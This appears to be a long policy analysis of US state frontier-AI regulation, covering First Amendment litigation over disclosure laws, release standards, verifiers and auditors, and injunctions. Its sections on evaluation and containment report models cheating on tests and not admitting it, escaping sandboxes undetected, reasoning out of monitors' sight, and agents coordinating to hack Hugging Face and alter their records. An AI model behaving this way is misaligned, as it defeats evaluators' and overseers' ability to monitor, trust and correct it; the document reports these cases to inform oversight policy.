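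xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* describes its three claims. The company argued that California was compelling it to speak and discriminating against its viewpoint, that publishing the summary would destroy the value of its trade secrets, and that the law was unconstitutionally vague.

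On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help customers choose between models. For example, before relying on a model for medical questions, a customer might want to know whether its developer had used certain medical data.

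xAI argued that California really wanted to expose biased data and so influence what its models say. Bernal was not persuaded, because the language about bias came from the California Labor Federation, which supported the bill, and not from the statute or any legislator. As in a preemption case, a challenger to a safety bill could search its sponsors' statements for such a motive.

Bernal then applied intermediate scrutiny. He was inclined to see the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, but the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertisements. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, though it had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits." Evidence might later show that the summaries are of little use to customers, or that California demanded more than it needed. The ruling kept the law in force but did not decide whether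 it is constitutional.

xAI appealed and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. It wants strict scrutiny, while California and its supporters want a more lenient test than Bernal's. In July, Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) announced a brief arguing that the public needs more transparency about generative AI. Another brief supporting California came from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and a coalition of 28 scholars and groups.

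*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the court heard the case on November 18 but had not published a ruling by November 28. The climate decision that the judges cited at the argument offers California limited reassurance, because it upheld only part of what the state had required.

### What the climate ruling means for AI risk reports

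On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a case about two California climate disclosure laws from 2023. SB 253, written by Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations (Scope 1), from the energy they buy (Scope 2) and from suppliers, customers and other outsiders (Scope 3). SB 261 applies to companies with revenue above $500 million, which must report publicly every second year on how climate change could hurt their finances.

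The judges voted 2 to 1 to let Scope 1 and 2 reporting proceed. The majority treated the reports as commercial speech because they contain facts about a company's own operations that matter to investors. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) reports that the court also accepted studies showing that mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7 to 8 percent. Judge Mark Bennett dissented in part. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*, he would have blocked all of SB 253, reasoning that information does not become commercial speech just because investors might find it useful.

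The court held that the Scope 3 reporting requirement and the whole of SB 261 probably fail strict scrutiny. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that SB 261 required companies to predict legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to make value judgments about how climate change should affect their strategies. The court saw these statements as opinions on a politically contested subject, which companies had to express in a framework the state chose. The ruling is preliminary, and California can still defend both laws at trial.

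SB 53 requires a frontier developer's transparency report to include summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and their results, so a typical report will contain both facts and predictions. A model's score on a virology test is a fact about the company's own product, much like the company's Scope 1 emissions, and so is a list of the safeguards it uses. A conclusion that the model is unlikely to help anyone start a pandemic is a prediction, which makes it more like an SB 261 report.

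California also has a decent defense of requiring predictions. SB 53 requires developers to summarize an assessment made under their own framework, about a product their customers are using, and they may honestly conclude that the risk is low. They do not have to say how politics might affect their business. This defense should be enough for a court to uphold the requirement to publish test results. After *Sanchez* and the ruling on children's risk reports, it may not be enough for the requirement to publish conclusions about catastrophic risk, which is probably the weakest part of SB 53 under the First Amendment.

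Evidence would be another problem. California could cite studies of emissions reporting, but it would struggle to find similar figures for AI risk reports because SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. The court in *Sanchez* also rejected the state's claim that it was preventing misleading speech, because the record did not show that companies routinely misled people about the climate. A legislature that wants to justify a law as preventing misleading speech should first collect examples of developers making misleading safety claims.

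*Sanchez* gives advocates of a release standard some encouragement. One reason SB 261 failed was that California could have regulated emissions directly instead of making companies write about climate risk. A developer that objects to publishing risk reports may therefore strengthen the state's case for regulating dangerous models directly.

### What a broad or narrow ruling would change

xAI would win a broad ruling if the Ninth Circuit decided that facts about training data are not commercial speech. Transformer reports that such a decision could endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, because all three make developers publish statements. If courts applied strict scrutiny to factual summaries, they would have little reason to be gentler with safety frameworks and risk assessments.

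A Ninth Circuit ruling against publication requirements would have a limited immediate effect. It would bind federal trial courts in California but not those in New York or Illinois, so developers would have to sue separately over the RAISE Act and SB 315. Even in California, the ruling would not stop the state from protecting whistleblowers or forbidding a dangerous release. It could threaten requirements for confidential filings, although the state would have a stronger case for those than for public reports.

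xAI could also win narrowly. Bernal noted that the company was challenging the law only as it applied to xAI, so the court could protect one company and leave the law in place for others. A ruling based on trade secrets would have little effect on the three frontier laws, which already let developers redact them.

A win for California could also be narrow. The judges might decide only that xAI has not yet produced enough evidence, or that a summary of training data is commercial speech. Neither ruling would settle whether a state can make a developer publish its view of catastrophic risk.

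### Trade secrets and vagueness

The trade secret claim relies on the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Bernal accepted that datasets might qualify as trade secrets, but xAI had not identified its own precisely enough, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a pesticide maker had no claim over data it submitted to register a product if it knew the government might disclose them, but could have one if the government had promised secrecy and then broken the promise. A state that reviews models should therefore specify in advance which test data it will keep confidential.

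xAI's vagueness claim was weak because AB 2013 follows the phrase "high-level summary" with a list of topics. A release standard that forbids "unreasonable risk" without naming any tests would be easier to attack. Courts tolerate more vagueness in laws that carry only civil penalties, but they are stricter if a law might discourage speech. Naming the tests, which would also have answered Hochul's complaint about the RAISE Act, would reduce the problem.

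### Whether code and model outputs are speech

A prior restraint is a rule or order that stops speech before it reaches the public, and courts presume that it is unconstitutional. To use that presumption against a release rule, a developer must show that the state is holding back speech. The developer is much more likely to succeed if the state's reason for the rule concerns the speech's message.

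The main cases about code come from the 1990s, when federal rules required a license to export strong encryption software, and posting it online counted as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three Ninth Circuit judges held that the license requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint. They reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas, and that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a license. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but never decided it because the government relaxed the rules. Developers can still make the same arguments, but no court has to follow the withdrawn opinion.

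The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and Michigan, held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected speech, but that courts should consider what the code does when deciding how far the government may regulate it. That decision is still good law there. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, applied similar reasoning in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). It upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

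A state would argue that model weights deserve less protection than source code because they are billions of numbers that no programmer can read as an explanation of anything. It would also cite the *Bernstein* panel, which stressed that not all software is expressive. A developer would answer that researchers publish weights so that others can study and build on them. A developer that keeps the weights and offers only a chatbot is not publishing code, so its free speech claim would have to be about the chatbot's answers.

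Courts have barely begun to decide whether an AI model's answers are speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial judge in Florida declined at an early stage of the case to treat a chatbot's output as speech, but let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. That right could matter more than the developer's own, because millions of people use these models to write and learn. In a 2024 case about social media, Justice Barrett questioned whether decisions a company leaves to an AI system still express a human's views.

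Even if model outputs are speech, a state may be able to regulate a release for reasons unrelated to their content. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that would ban the app in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, but used intermediate scrutiny because Congress was worried about China collecting Americans' data, not about the content of the videos. A state could similarly argue that it is trying to prevent cyberattacks, though it could not expect the deference that courts give Congress on national security.

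### Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools

Minnesota's law, HF 1606, is closer to a release standard than any disclosure law because it regulates what an AI tool lets its users do. Companies that control websites, apps or other software may not let people use them to create realistic fake nude images of identifiable individuals. The penalty is up to $500,000 per violation. The bill passed with one vote against it and took effect on August 1, 2026.

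xAI sued on July 27. It accepted that Minnesota may try to stop people from distributing fake nude images without consent, but argued that the law also covers images the person agreed to or even made, according to the Associated Press story published by WTOP. xAI also objected that a company can be liable despite good-faith efforts to prevent such images. Texas has a narrower law, under which a company is liable if it knew that the person had not consented or failed to remove the image promptly after a complaint.

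The Justice Department criticized Minnesota's nudify ban in an August filing for going further than federal law, but took no position on whether to suspend it (Constantin, 2026, *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban*). On September 4, the trial judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because of xAI's delay, and did not discuss whether the company was likely to win (AI Challenge Watch).

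On October 2 the Eighth Circuit suspended the law while xAI appeals. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. Courts consider a challenger's chance of winning before they grant such an order, so the judges probably saw some merit in xAI's case. But it's unclear whether they objected to the missing consent exception, the strict liability or something else, so the order is very weak evidence of how they would view a release standard for frontier models.

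The two kinds of law also address different harms. Minnesota's law targets images, which courts have long protected, because of what they show. A frontier release standard aims to prevent killing and sabotage, and some of those dangers, such as an AI agent attacking a power grid by itself, involve hardly any communication with a person. Still, xAI's complaint suggests that a release standard would be easier to defend if it excused developers that took reasonable care and did not block models merely for discussing dangerous subjects.

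### When a license becomes censorship

Prior approval raises the most serious First Amendment problem because an official can delay a release without proving anything to a judge. In the leading case, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), Maryland required theaters to get a state board's approval before showing a film, and a Baltimore theater owner was convicted of showing one without seeking it. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the law barred exhibitors from showing a film while they fought the board in court, with no assurance of a prompt decision.

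*Freedman* requires three safeguards when a state licenses speech based on its content. The censor must go to court and prove that the speech is unprotected, any ban before the court rules must be brief, and the court must decide promptly.

These safeguards conflict with requiring a safety demonstration before release, because *Freedman* puts the burden of proof on the state, while a demonstration puts it on the developer. If courts treated approval of a model like approval of a film, the state could delay release briefly while it reviewed the developer's evidence, but it would have to sue within a short time to block the release.

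The state would prefer courts to follow *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), which concerned Chicago's permit requirement for park events with more than 50 people. The Supreme Court held that the city did not need to follow *Freedman*, because officials were not judging what people would say at the events. The rules were sufficient because they gave officials clear grounds for refusing a permit and let applicants go to court.

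A court would have to decide which of these cases a safety test more closely resembles. Suppose a state requires a developer to show that its model will not give usable instructions for making a nerve agent. The developer could argue that this regulates content, since an evaluator has to read the answers. The state could reply that it cares whether the instructions work, not what opinion they express. In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), a federal judge barred a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. The ruling gives states some support, though it came from one trial judge and relied on a federal statute about nuclear secrets.

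The state's position would be stronger if its test measured what people can do with the model. For example, evaluators could compare how well novices with and without the model perform a harmless laboratory task that resembles a step in making a weapon. The position would be much weaker if the test also covered political bias or misinformation, because officials would then be judging opinions.

### How exposed each level is

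The table gives a rough estimate of the First Amendment risk at each level, assuming that the law covers only catastrophic risks.

| Requirement | Risk | Drafting choices that reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | Low for test results, high for published predictions | Require facts about the model and let developers file their predictions confidentially |
| Plan duty | Low for following the plan, moderate for publishing it | Have developers publish the policies they actually use, without prescribing opinions about AI |
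| Audit duty | Low to moderate | Have the auditor report to the state, which can publish a summary in its own name |
| Release standard | Moderate for hosted models, higher for published weights | Test what the model enables people to do, and excuse reasonable care |
| Prior approval | High | Set clear grounds for refusal, a short deadline and a quick route to court |

Confidential filing helps because the developer does not have to tell its customers something it disputes. The First Amendment still applies, as the Ninth Circuit's decision on children's risk reports shows, and confidentiality makes it harder for the public to check whether officials are doing their job. The state could address part of that problem by publishing a summary in its own name. In *NIFLA*, the Supreme Court similarly pointed out that California could have advertised its services itself.

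The release rule should also be written to survive if a court strikes down the public reporting requirement. SB 253 has a clause meant to save the rest of the law if one part fails, but the Ninth Circuit still sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether the Scope 1 and 2 duties can stand without Scope 3. A safety bill should include such a clause and put the release standard in a separate section with its own definitions and evidence requirements. If the standard applied only to risks described in a published report, it would fail if a court struck down the reporting requirement.

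## Who judges the developer's evidence, and what a state can do with the answer

Even if a release rule survives in court, someone still has to judge whether the developer's evidence is good enough. No state agency does this for frontier models today. Current tests also can't demonstrate that a model is safe, though they can show that it is dangerous.

### What a safety demonstration would contain

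A full demonstration would combine tests of dangerous capabilities, tests of safeguards, and a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Capability tests measure whether a model can help cause the harms that the statute covers. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that evaluators usually give the model questions or scenarios and analyze its responses. They might ask it to correct a faulty virology procedure, or give it a practice network to break into. In June, Anthropic's Amodei proposed that outsiders test four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The proposal appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a California bill on AI verifiers. The catastrophic risks listed in current state laws include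 most of these areas, but not automated research.

Safeguard tests measure whether the developer's protections work. For example, testers try to trick the model into answering requests it should refuse. A model with a dangerous capability could still pass if nobody could get past its safeguards. If the developer publishes the model's weights, safeguards that users can remove should count for little.

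The written argument, often called a safety case, connects the results to a conclusion. In it, a developer might concede that a model knows how to culture a dangerous virus, but argue that filters block such requests and that monitors would catch any that get through. Each step depends on evidence that a reviewer can question. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) calls the ability to monitor a model "a core pillar" of OpenAI's safety cases.

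Companies disagree about whether anyone can express the remaining risk as a number. At a New York City Council hearing in October, Anthropic's representative said the company publishes estimates of how likely certain threats are. Google's representative replied that there is no rigorous scientific basis for assigning precise probabilities to some catastrophic risks, according to ABC Color's *Las empresas de IA defienden sus controles de seguridad* (2026). If Google is right, a law requiring proof of a risk below one in a million would amount to an indefinite ban.

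The council's speaker, Julie Menin, also asked four companies to commit under oath not to release a model that failed an internal test or an evaluation by outsiders the companies had not chosen. OpenAI's representative said the company would not launch models it did not consider safe, which leaves the decision with OpenAI.

### Why passing the tests does not prove safety

Test results may not carry over to ordinary use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the settings tested. Results can also depend on the instructions the model is given. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would attack outsiders during simulated cybersecurity tasks. Astra completed an attack through other people's software in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3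 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate fell substantially when testers told the model explicitly that anything not listed was off limits, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. A statute that requires a model to pass a test without specifying the instructions would let the developer choose ones that make the test easier to pass.

Models also often suspect that they are being tested. OpenAI found that six models wrote down this suspicion in 57 to 83.7 percent of attempts at one test. In real use of its coding tool, Codex, the figure was 4.6 to 23.5 percent, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). These figures exclude any suspicion that a model did not write down. If suspicion changes a model's behavior, a good test result gives the state weaker evidence of how the model will behave for customers.

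Models also cheat on tests. AISI ran five leading models through 475 tests each, and all five cheated by looking up answers online, working around network restrictions or probing the test software. The models admitted wrongdoing less than half the time when researchers asked, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, which errs on the side of caution in a test of dangerous capabilities. But a model that cheats while checking safeguards could hide a real flaw.

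Evaluators try to catch such behavior by reading a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on December 2, 2026, reports that this method is becoming less reliable. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

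*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary from 凤凰网科技, reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. A model that can do this much unwritten reasoning could also plan something harmful without leaving a record.

AISI then told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed test environments, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. But Mythos refused to try in 64 percent of all runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of the total. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off.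 The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

Showing a monitor more of a model's reasoning does not always help it catch violations. In one simulation, a newer OpenAI model missed 19 percent of GPT-6 Astra's violations when given only the actions, and 51 percent when also given the full chain of thought. Exame notes that OpenAI did not explain the difference or disclose how many records it compared. A plausible explanation in the chain of thought may have led the monitor to miss violations. Pachocki expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

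Astra nevertheless did better than its predecessor on several safety tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it produced about half as many serious warnings, Financial Express reports. A regulator would have to decide how much of the improvement came from better behavior and how much from weaker detection, and could not do so from the test scores alone.

The tests are still worth requiring because a failure is strong evidence that a model is dangerous. A pass is weak evidence of safety, so a release rule should let the state reopen its decision when new evidence appears and require monitoring after release.

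### Four possible judges

The developer, a paid auditor, a state agency or a federal body could judge the evidence.

| Judge | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Full access to the model and its records | Profits from a favorable answer |
| Paid auditor | Specialist skills and some distance from the developer | Needs the developer's money and cooperation |
| State agency | Public authority and accountability | Few specialists and no classified information |
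| Federal testing body | Access to national security expertise | No binding power over releases today |

Current state laws leave the judgment to developers. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California committee that reviews AI bills, warns that companies may test their models to reassure the public without looking for problems. She thinks strong legal requirements can prevent that. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, sees a risk in such requirements because organizations tend to do the minimum the law demands. Both comments appear in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). A rule that names specific tests but lets the evaluator add others would reduce both risks.

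A state agency could not easily do all the testing itself. California's Government Operations Agency estimated that just enrolling auditors and taking complaints about them would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). That estimate was for an early version of the program, which involved no testing of models. The state would also have to compete with AI companies on salary for the same people.

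A federal body could combine national security knowledge with a larger budget. But two experts quoted by Common Dreams, a progressive news site, say that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face hack. Congress has not passed the Great American AI Act, whose June draft would have assigned a Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate models and license independent verification organizations, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

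AISI shows that a government can build a capable testing body, but a public body isn't guaranteed access to the models it tests. OpenAI temporarily asked the institute to use only OpenAI's own models to process Astra's full reasoning. The institute said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare, according to Exame. A state tester without a legal right to the model would have the same problem.

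The most workable arrangement is probably for outside specialists to run the tests and report directly to a state agency, which would need only enough experts to question the report and make the final decision. Leaving that decision to the agency also avoids a possible challenge under the state's constitution, since a developer might object to the state giving a private company power over another company's product.

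### How California will choose verifiers and register auditors

California has begun to set up a system of outside reviewers. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a process for designating independent verification organizations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Neither law requires anyone to hire these organizations or auditors.

Under SB 813, the Government Operations Agency must write the application requirements and selection criteria for verifiers by January 1, 2028. The agency is to consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, employs people with enough technical expertise and manages its conflicts of interest, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A verifier may accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, but the fee cannot depend on the result. Each verifier must report annually to the agency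 and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. The agency must also write procedures for suspending verifiers that mislead it or fall below appropriate standards.

The statute says that it does not require an audit as a condition of developing or deploying a model, and that designation is not a state endorsement of any AI system. The office of the bill's author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, calls the law a voluntary framework in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

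An earlier version of the act would have created a seven-member commission to set safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about every industry that uses AI, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Lawmakers dropped the commission, and the final act relies on working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies.

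After the change, applicants under SB 813 propose their own benchmarks and methods, so two designated verifiers could apply different tests to the same model, and a developer could hire the more lenient one. A release rule that used SB 813 would need to add a minimum set of tests that every verifier must run.

AB 1405 regulates a wider group of auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors may not audit their own work or assign anyone who, as an employee of the audited company, had a material role in the subject of the audit during the previous 12 months. They must keep their records for ten years. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond. Licensed accountants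 can satisfy the independence and reporting rules by following those of their own profession.

The final act places weaker limits than earlier versions did on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit. The 2025 bill would have barred an auditor from working for the audited company for a year after the audit, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The enacted text only forbids individuals to seek, negotiate or accept such a job while they are participating in the audit, so they could apply as soon as their work on it ends.

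The register may also omit the people who matter most for a release decision. A "covered AI audit" assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law, and a laboratory that measures whether a model can help make a weapon is arguably not doing that. AB 1405 usefully requires auditors to disclose serious gaps in their access, but they send the report to the audited company, and the act does not require anyone to publish it or file it with the state. A release rule should count capability tests as covered audits and require that the state receive the full report.

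CalMatters reported in November that Newsom had since sped up implementation of both laws. Even so, a legislature that wants a release rule to start in 2027 may not have enough designated verifiers by then.

### Pressure on auditors and limits on their access

Even if rules ban payment for a favorable result, auditors still have a subtler reason to please a company, because they want to be hired again. Rif Saurous works for METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. At a California Senate hearing in October, Saurous said that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them, according to CalMatters. Bauer-Kahan has heard similar worries from evaluators and asked what they avoid saying to keep their access and contracts.

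This testimony is about incentives and includes no example of a report that an evaluator softened. Lawmakers should still take it seriously, because it comes from people inside the business who gain nothing obvious by admitting it. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. She suggests that companies and governments pay evaluators from a shared fund, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

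With a shared fund, a company no longer pays its evaluator directly, but it still chooses the evaluator and could avoid a critic. The state could prevent this by assigning evaluators itself, as Newsom's expert panel suggested in November. Illinois, by contrast, lets developers choose the auditor for its yearly audit.

Outside investigators need access to models and data as much as they need money. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI engaged METR and Redwood Research to examine how its models had behaved. METR said its review would be brief and answer a specific set of questions, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. The review was not a full investigation of the cause. METR wants outside investigators of the worst incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyze the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging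 Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

Staff may also hesitate to talk to outside evaluators. OpenAI fired three employees around the start of October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes that, and the public facts do not show who is right. Either way, a release law should protect employees who answer an evaluator's questions, since current whistleblower rules focus on reports to officials or managers.

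More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking companies to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff. Anthropic's proposed federal framework would let evaluators see unredacted risk reports and publish their disagreements, while keeping trade secrets confidential. A state could put these terms into law. The right to publish may be the most valuable of them, because an evaluator that cannot say it disagrees with the developer is of little use to anyone outside the company.

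### Why release may be too late

The most serious incidents of 2026 happened before or apart from any release. Fortune reported that OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face to try to steal the answers to a test they were taking. OpenAI said an internal research prototype was mainly responsible and the models were running with reduced safeguards. METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorized message board, and that around 700 took part in the attack. TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents also experimented with altering their records.

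Anthropic's agents have escaped too. *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, reports that agents from both companies got out of controlled environments during security tests and hacked other companies' systems. The Decoder reports that METR has counted 44 cases in which leading companies' agents escaped from a test, fabricated results or did something their users did not want.

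Government testers can also have trouble containing the models they test. AISI once misconfigured a cybersecurity test so that nobody could solve it. The model kept trying, and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own test systems. This set off a security alert, and AISI says the attempt caused no damage. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside test environments.

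These incidents complicate the case for more testing before release. Evaluators often have to turn safeguards off to find out what a model can do, and they may give it hacking tools and a target. A law that requires more of these tests without rules for containment could make an accident more likely. Such a law should at least require developers and verifiers to isolate a model from the live internet during dangerous tests, monitor it with a system it cannot alter, and report any escape, even if nobody is hurt.

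A better rule would also have an earlier checkpoint. The developer would have to complete a basic set of tests in isolation before using a new model widely inside the company or giving it access to outside systems. The full demonstration would follow before release. SB 1047 came close to this in 2024 because its ban covered most internal use. California, where the main developers are based, could impose an earlier checkpoint more easily than Illinois or New York.

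### What the developer can do after a refusal

A state could approve a release fully, refuse it, or approve it with conditions. The conditions could allow a hosted version but not downloadable weights, limit the model to selected customers, or require more monitoring for the first few months. If the state refuses, the developer can block users there, withhold the model everywhere, move, or sue.

The developer of a hosted model would most likely respond by blocking users in the state. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks until it had made changes. Pornhub blocked visitors from Texas in 2024 rather than follow the state's age verification law. These disputes did not concern catastrophic risk, but they show that large online services can withdraw from a single jurisdiction and sometimes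 do.

A developer's decision to comply with a state's rules or leave depends largely on the size of the state's market. Suppose a new model would earn an extra $600 million a year, spread across the country by population, and the state's tests cost $20 million. California's share of that revenue would be about $70 million, Illinois's about $22 million and Iowa's about $6 million. The developer would have good reason to pay for the tests in California and might do so in Illinois, but it would need more than three years to recover the cost in Iowa. A small state would therefore have more influence if it accepted tests that a larger state already required.

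Blocking a model has a more basic weakness. If Illinois keeps a model from its residents, someone in Indiana can still use it to attack a power company in Chicago, and the company's own security staff may lose a tool that could help them find the vulnerability first. Blocking the model fully protects Illinois only if it leads the developer to fix or withhold the model everywhere. But the more a state relies on that nationwide effect, the more easily a developer can argue that the state is regulating the whole country.

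A state could respond that a refusal may still limit misuse by its own residents and would warn other states and federal officials. Those benefits are real but smaller than the benefit of preventing the release altogether. Their limited size weakens the state's case under *Pike* balancing, since a court would ask how much safety the local ban provides.

Moving the company's headquarters would not avoid a rule about offering models to the state's residents. It would help only against duties that depend on where staff train, test or use a model, and only if the company moved that work as well as its official address.

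A lawsuit could delay enforcement for months, as in Colorado and Minnesota, where courts paused AI laws without deciding whether they were constitutional. The release law should therefore require the agency to give written reasons and say whether a refusal remains in force during an appeal. The agency will also need a record of the tests, because a judge is unlikely to defer to a bare statement that the model seemed dangerous.

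### Hosted models and downloadable weights

A state can enforce a refusal fairly well against a hosted model. The developer can check a customer's billing address and estimate the user's location from the internet connection. An investigator can test this by trying to open an account from inside the state. If the model is available there, the attorney general can ask a court for penalties or an order to turn it off for residents, even if the servers are in another state.

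Some residents will get around the block with a virtual private network, which makes a connection appear to come from somewhere else, and some people just across the border will lose access by mistake. Business customers are harder to sort by state, because a national bank may buy access in New York for employees in ten states. A law could require the developer to take reasonable steps to exclude residents, and require large customers to promise not to offer the model in the state. It should not penalize the developer for every person who evades the block.

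A developer cannot keep published weights out of one state. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone posted them publicly within about a week. In 2024 Meta's license for some Llama 3.2 models withheld permission from people living in the European Union, but a license does not stop others from sending them the files. Similarly, if a developer blocked downloads from one state, a single person elsewhere could post a copy that the state's residents could download.

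The state can still act against businesses that host or sell the model to its residents, but it cannot realistically find every private copy. The developer also cannot monitor those copies or restore safeguards that users have removed. A suspension order, such as one issued under the shutdown power California is considering, would come too late to stop people from using them.

A release rule for open weights has almost no practical value once someone has published them. A ban on offering the files to residents is easier to defend in court but would barely reduce the danger. Banning publication anywhere would work much better, but most states probably lack the authority to do it. California has a stronger claim to authority when a company's staff publish the files from an office in the state, although the company could try to avoid the rule by having an employee in Nevada upload them.

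## Using lawsuits to make safety a condition of release

A state can also try to hold back a model without passing a new law. Its attorney general can ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, under laws that apply to every business. Consumer protection statutes forbid unfair and deceptive practices, and public nuisance law covers conduct that unreasonably endangers a community's health or safety. Since June 2026, ten states have sued OpenAI on such grounds, and four nonprofits have sued five developers. Most of these plaintiffs want courts to limit new models, but no court appears to have done so.

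### What a plaintiff must prove

A plaintiff must first show that the company is breaking the law or is about to. Under the tests in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment.

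These tests suit a claim that a company falsely advertised its chatbot as safe for teenagers. They are harder to apply to an engineered pandemic that may never happen, because nobody has been injured yet and most of the victims would not be the company's customers.

The remedy also has to match the violation. If OpenAI misled customers about safety, a judge can order it to correct its advertising. To stop it from training its next model, the judge would need another reason, such as a finding that inadequate testing is itself an unfair practice.

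Plaintiffs who want to stop a release cannot wait years for a trial, so they ask for a temporary injunction. Courts generally consider whether the plaintiff is likely to win and would suffer irreparable harm without the order, how the order would affect each side, and what the public interest requires. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs in federal court must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. State courts have their own versions of the test.

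That requirement is the main obstacle for anyone suing to prevent a catastrophe. A 1 percent chance of a disaster that kills 10,000 people amounts to 100 expected deaths, but a judge could still refuse an injunction because the disaster is unlikely. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon* reports that lawyers are skeptical about suing before disaster strikes.

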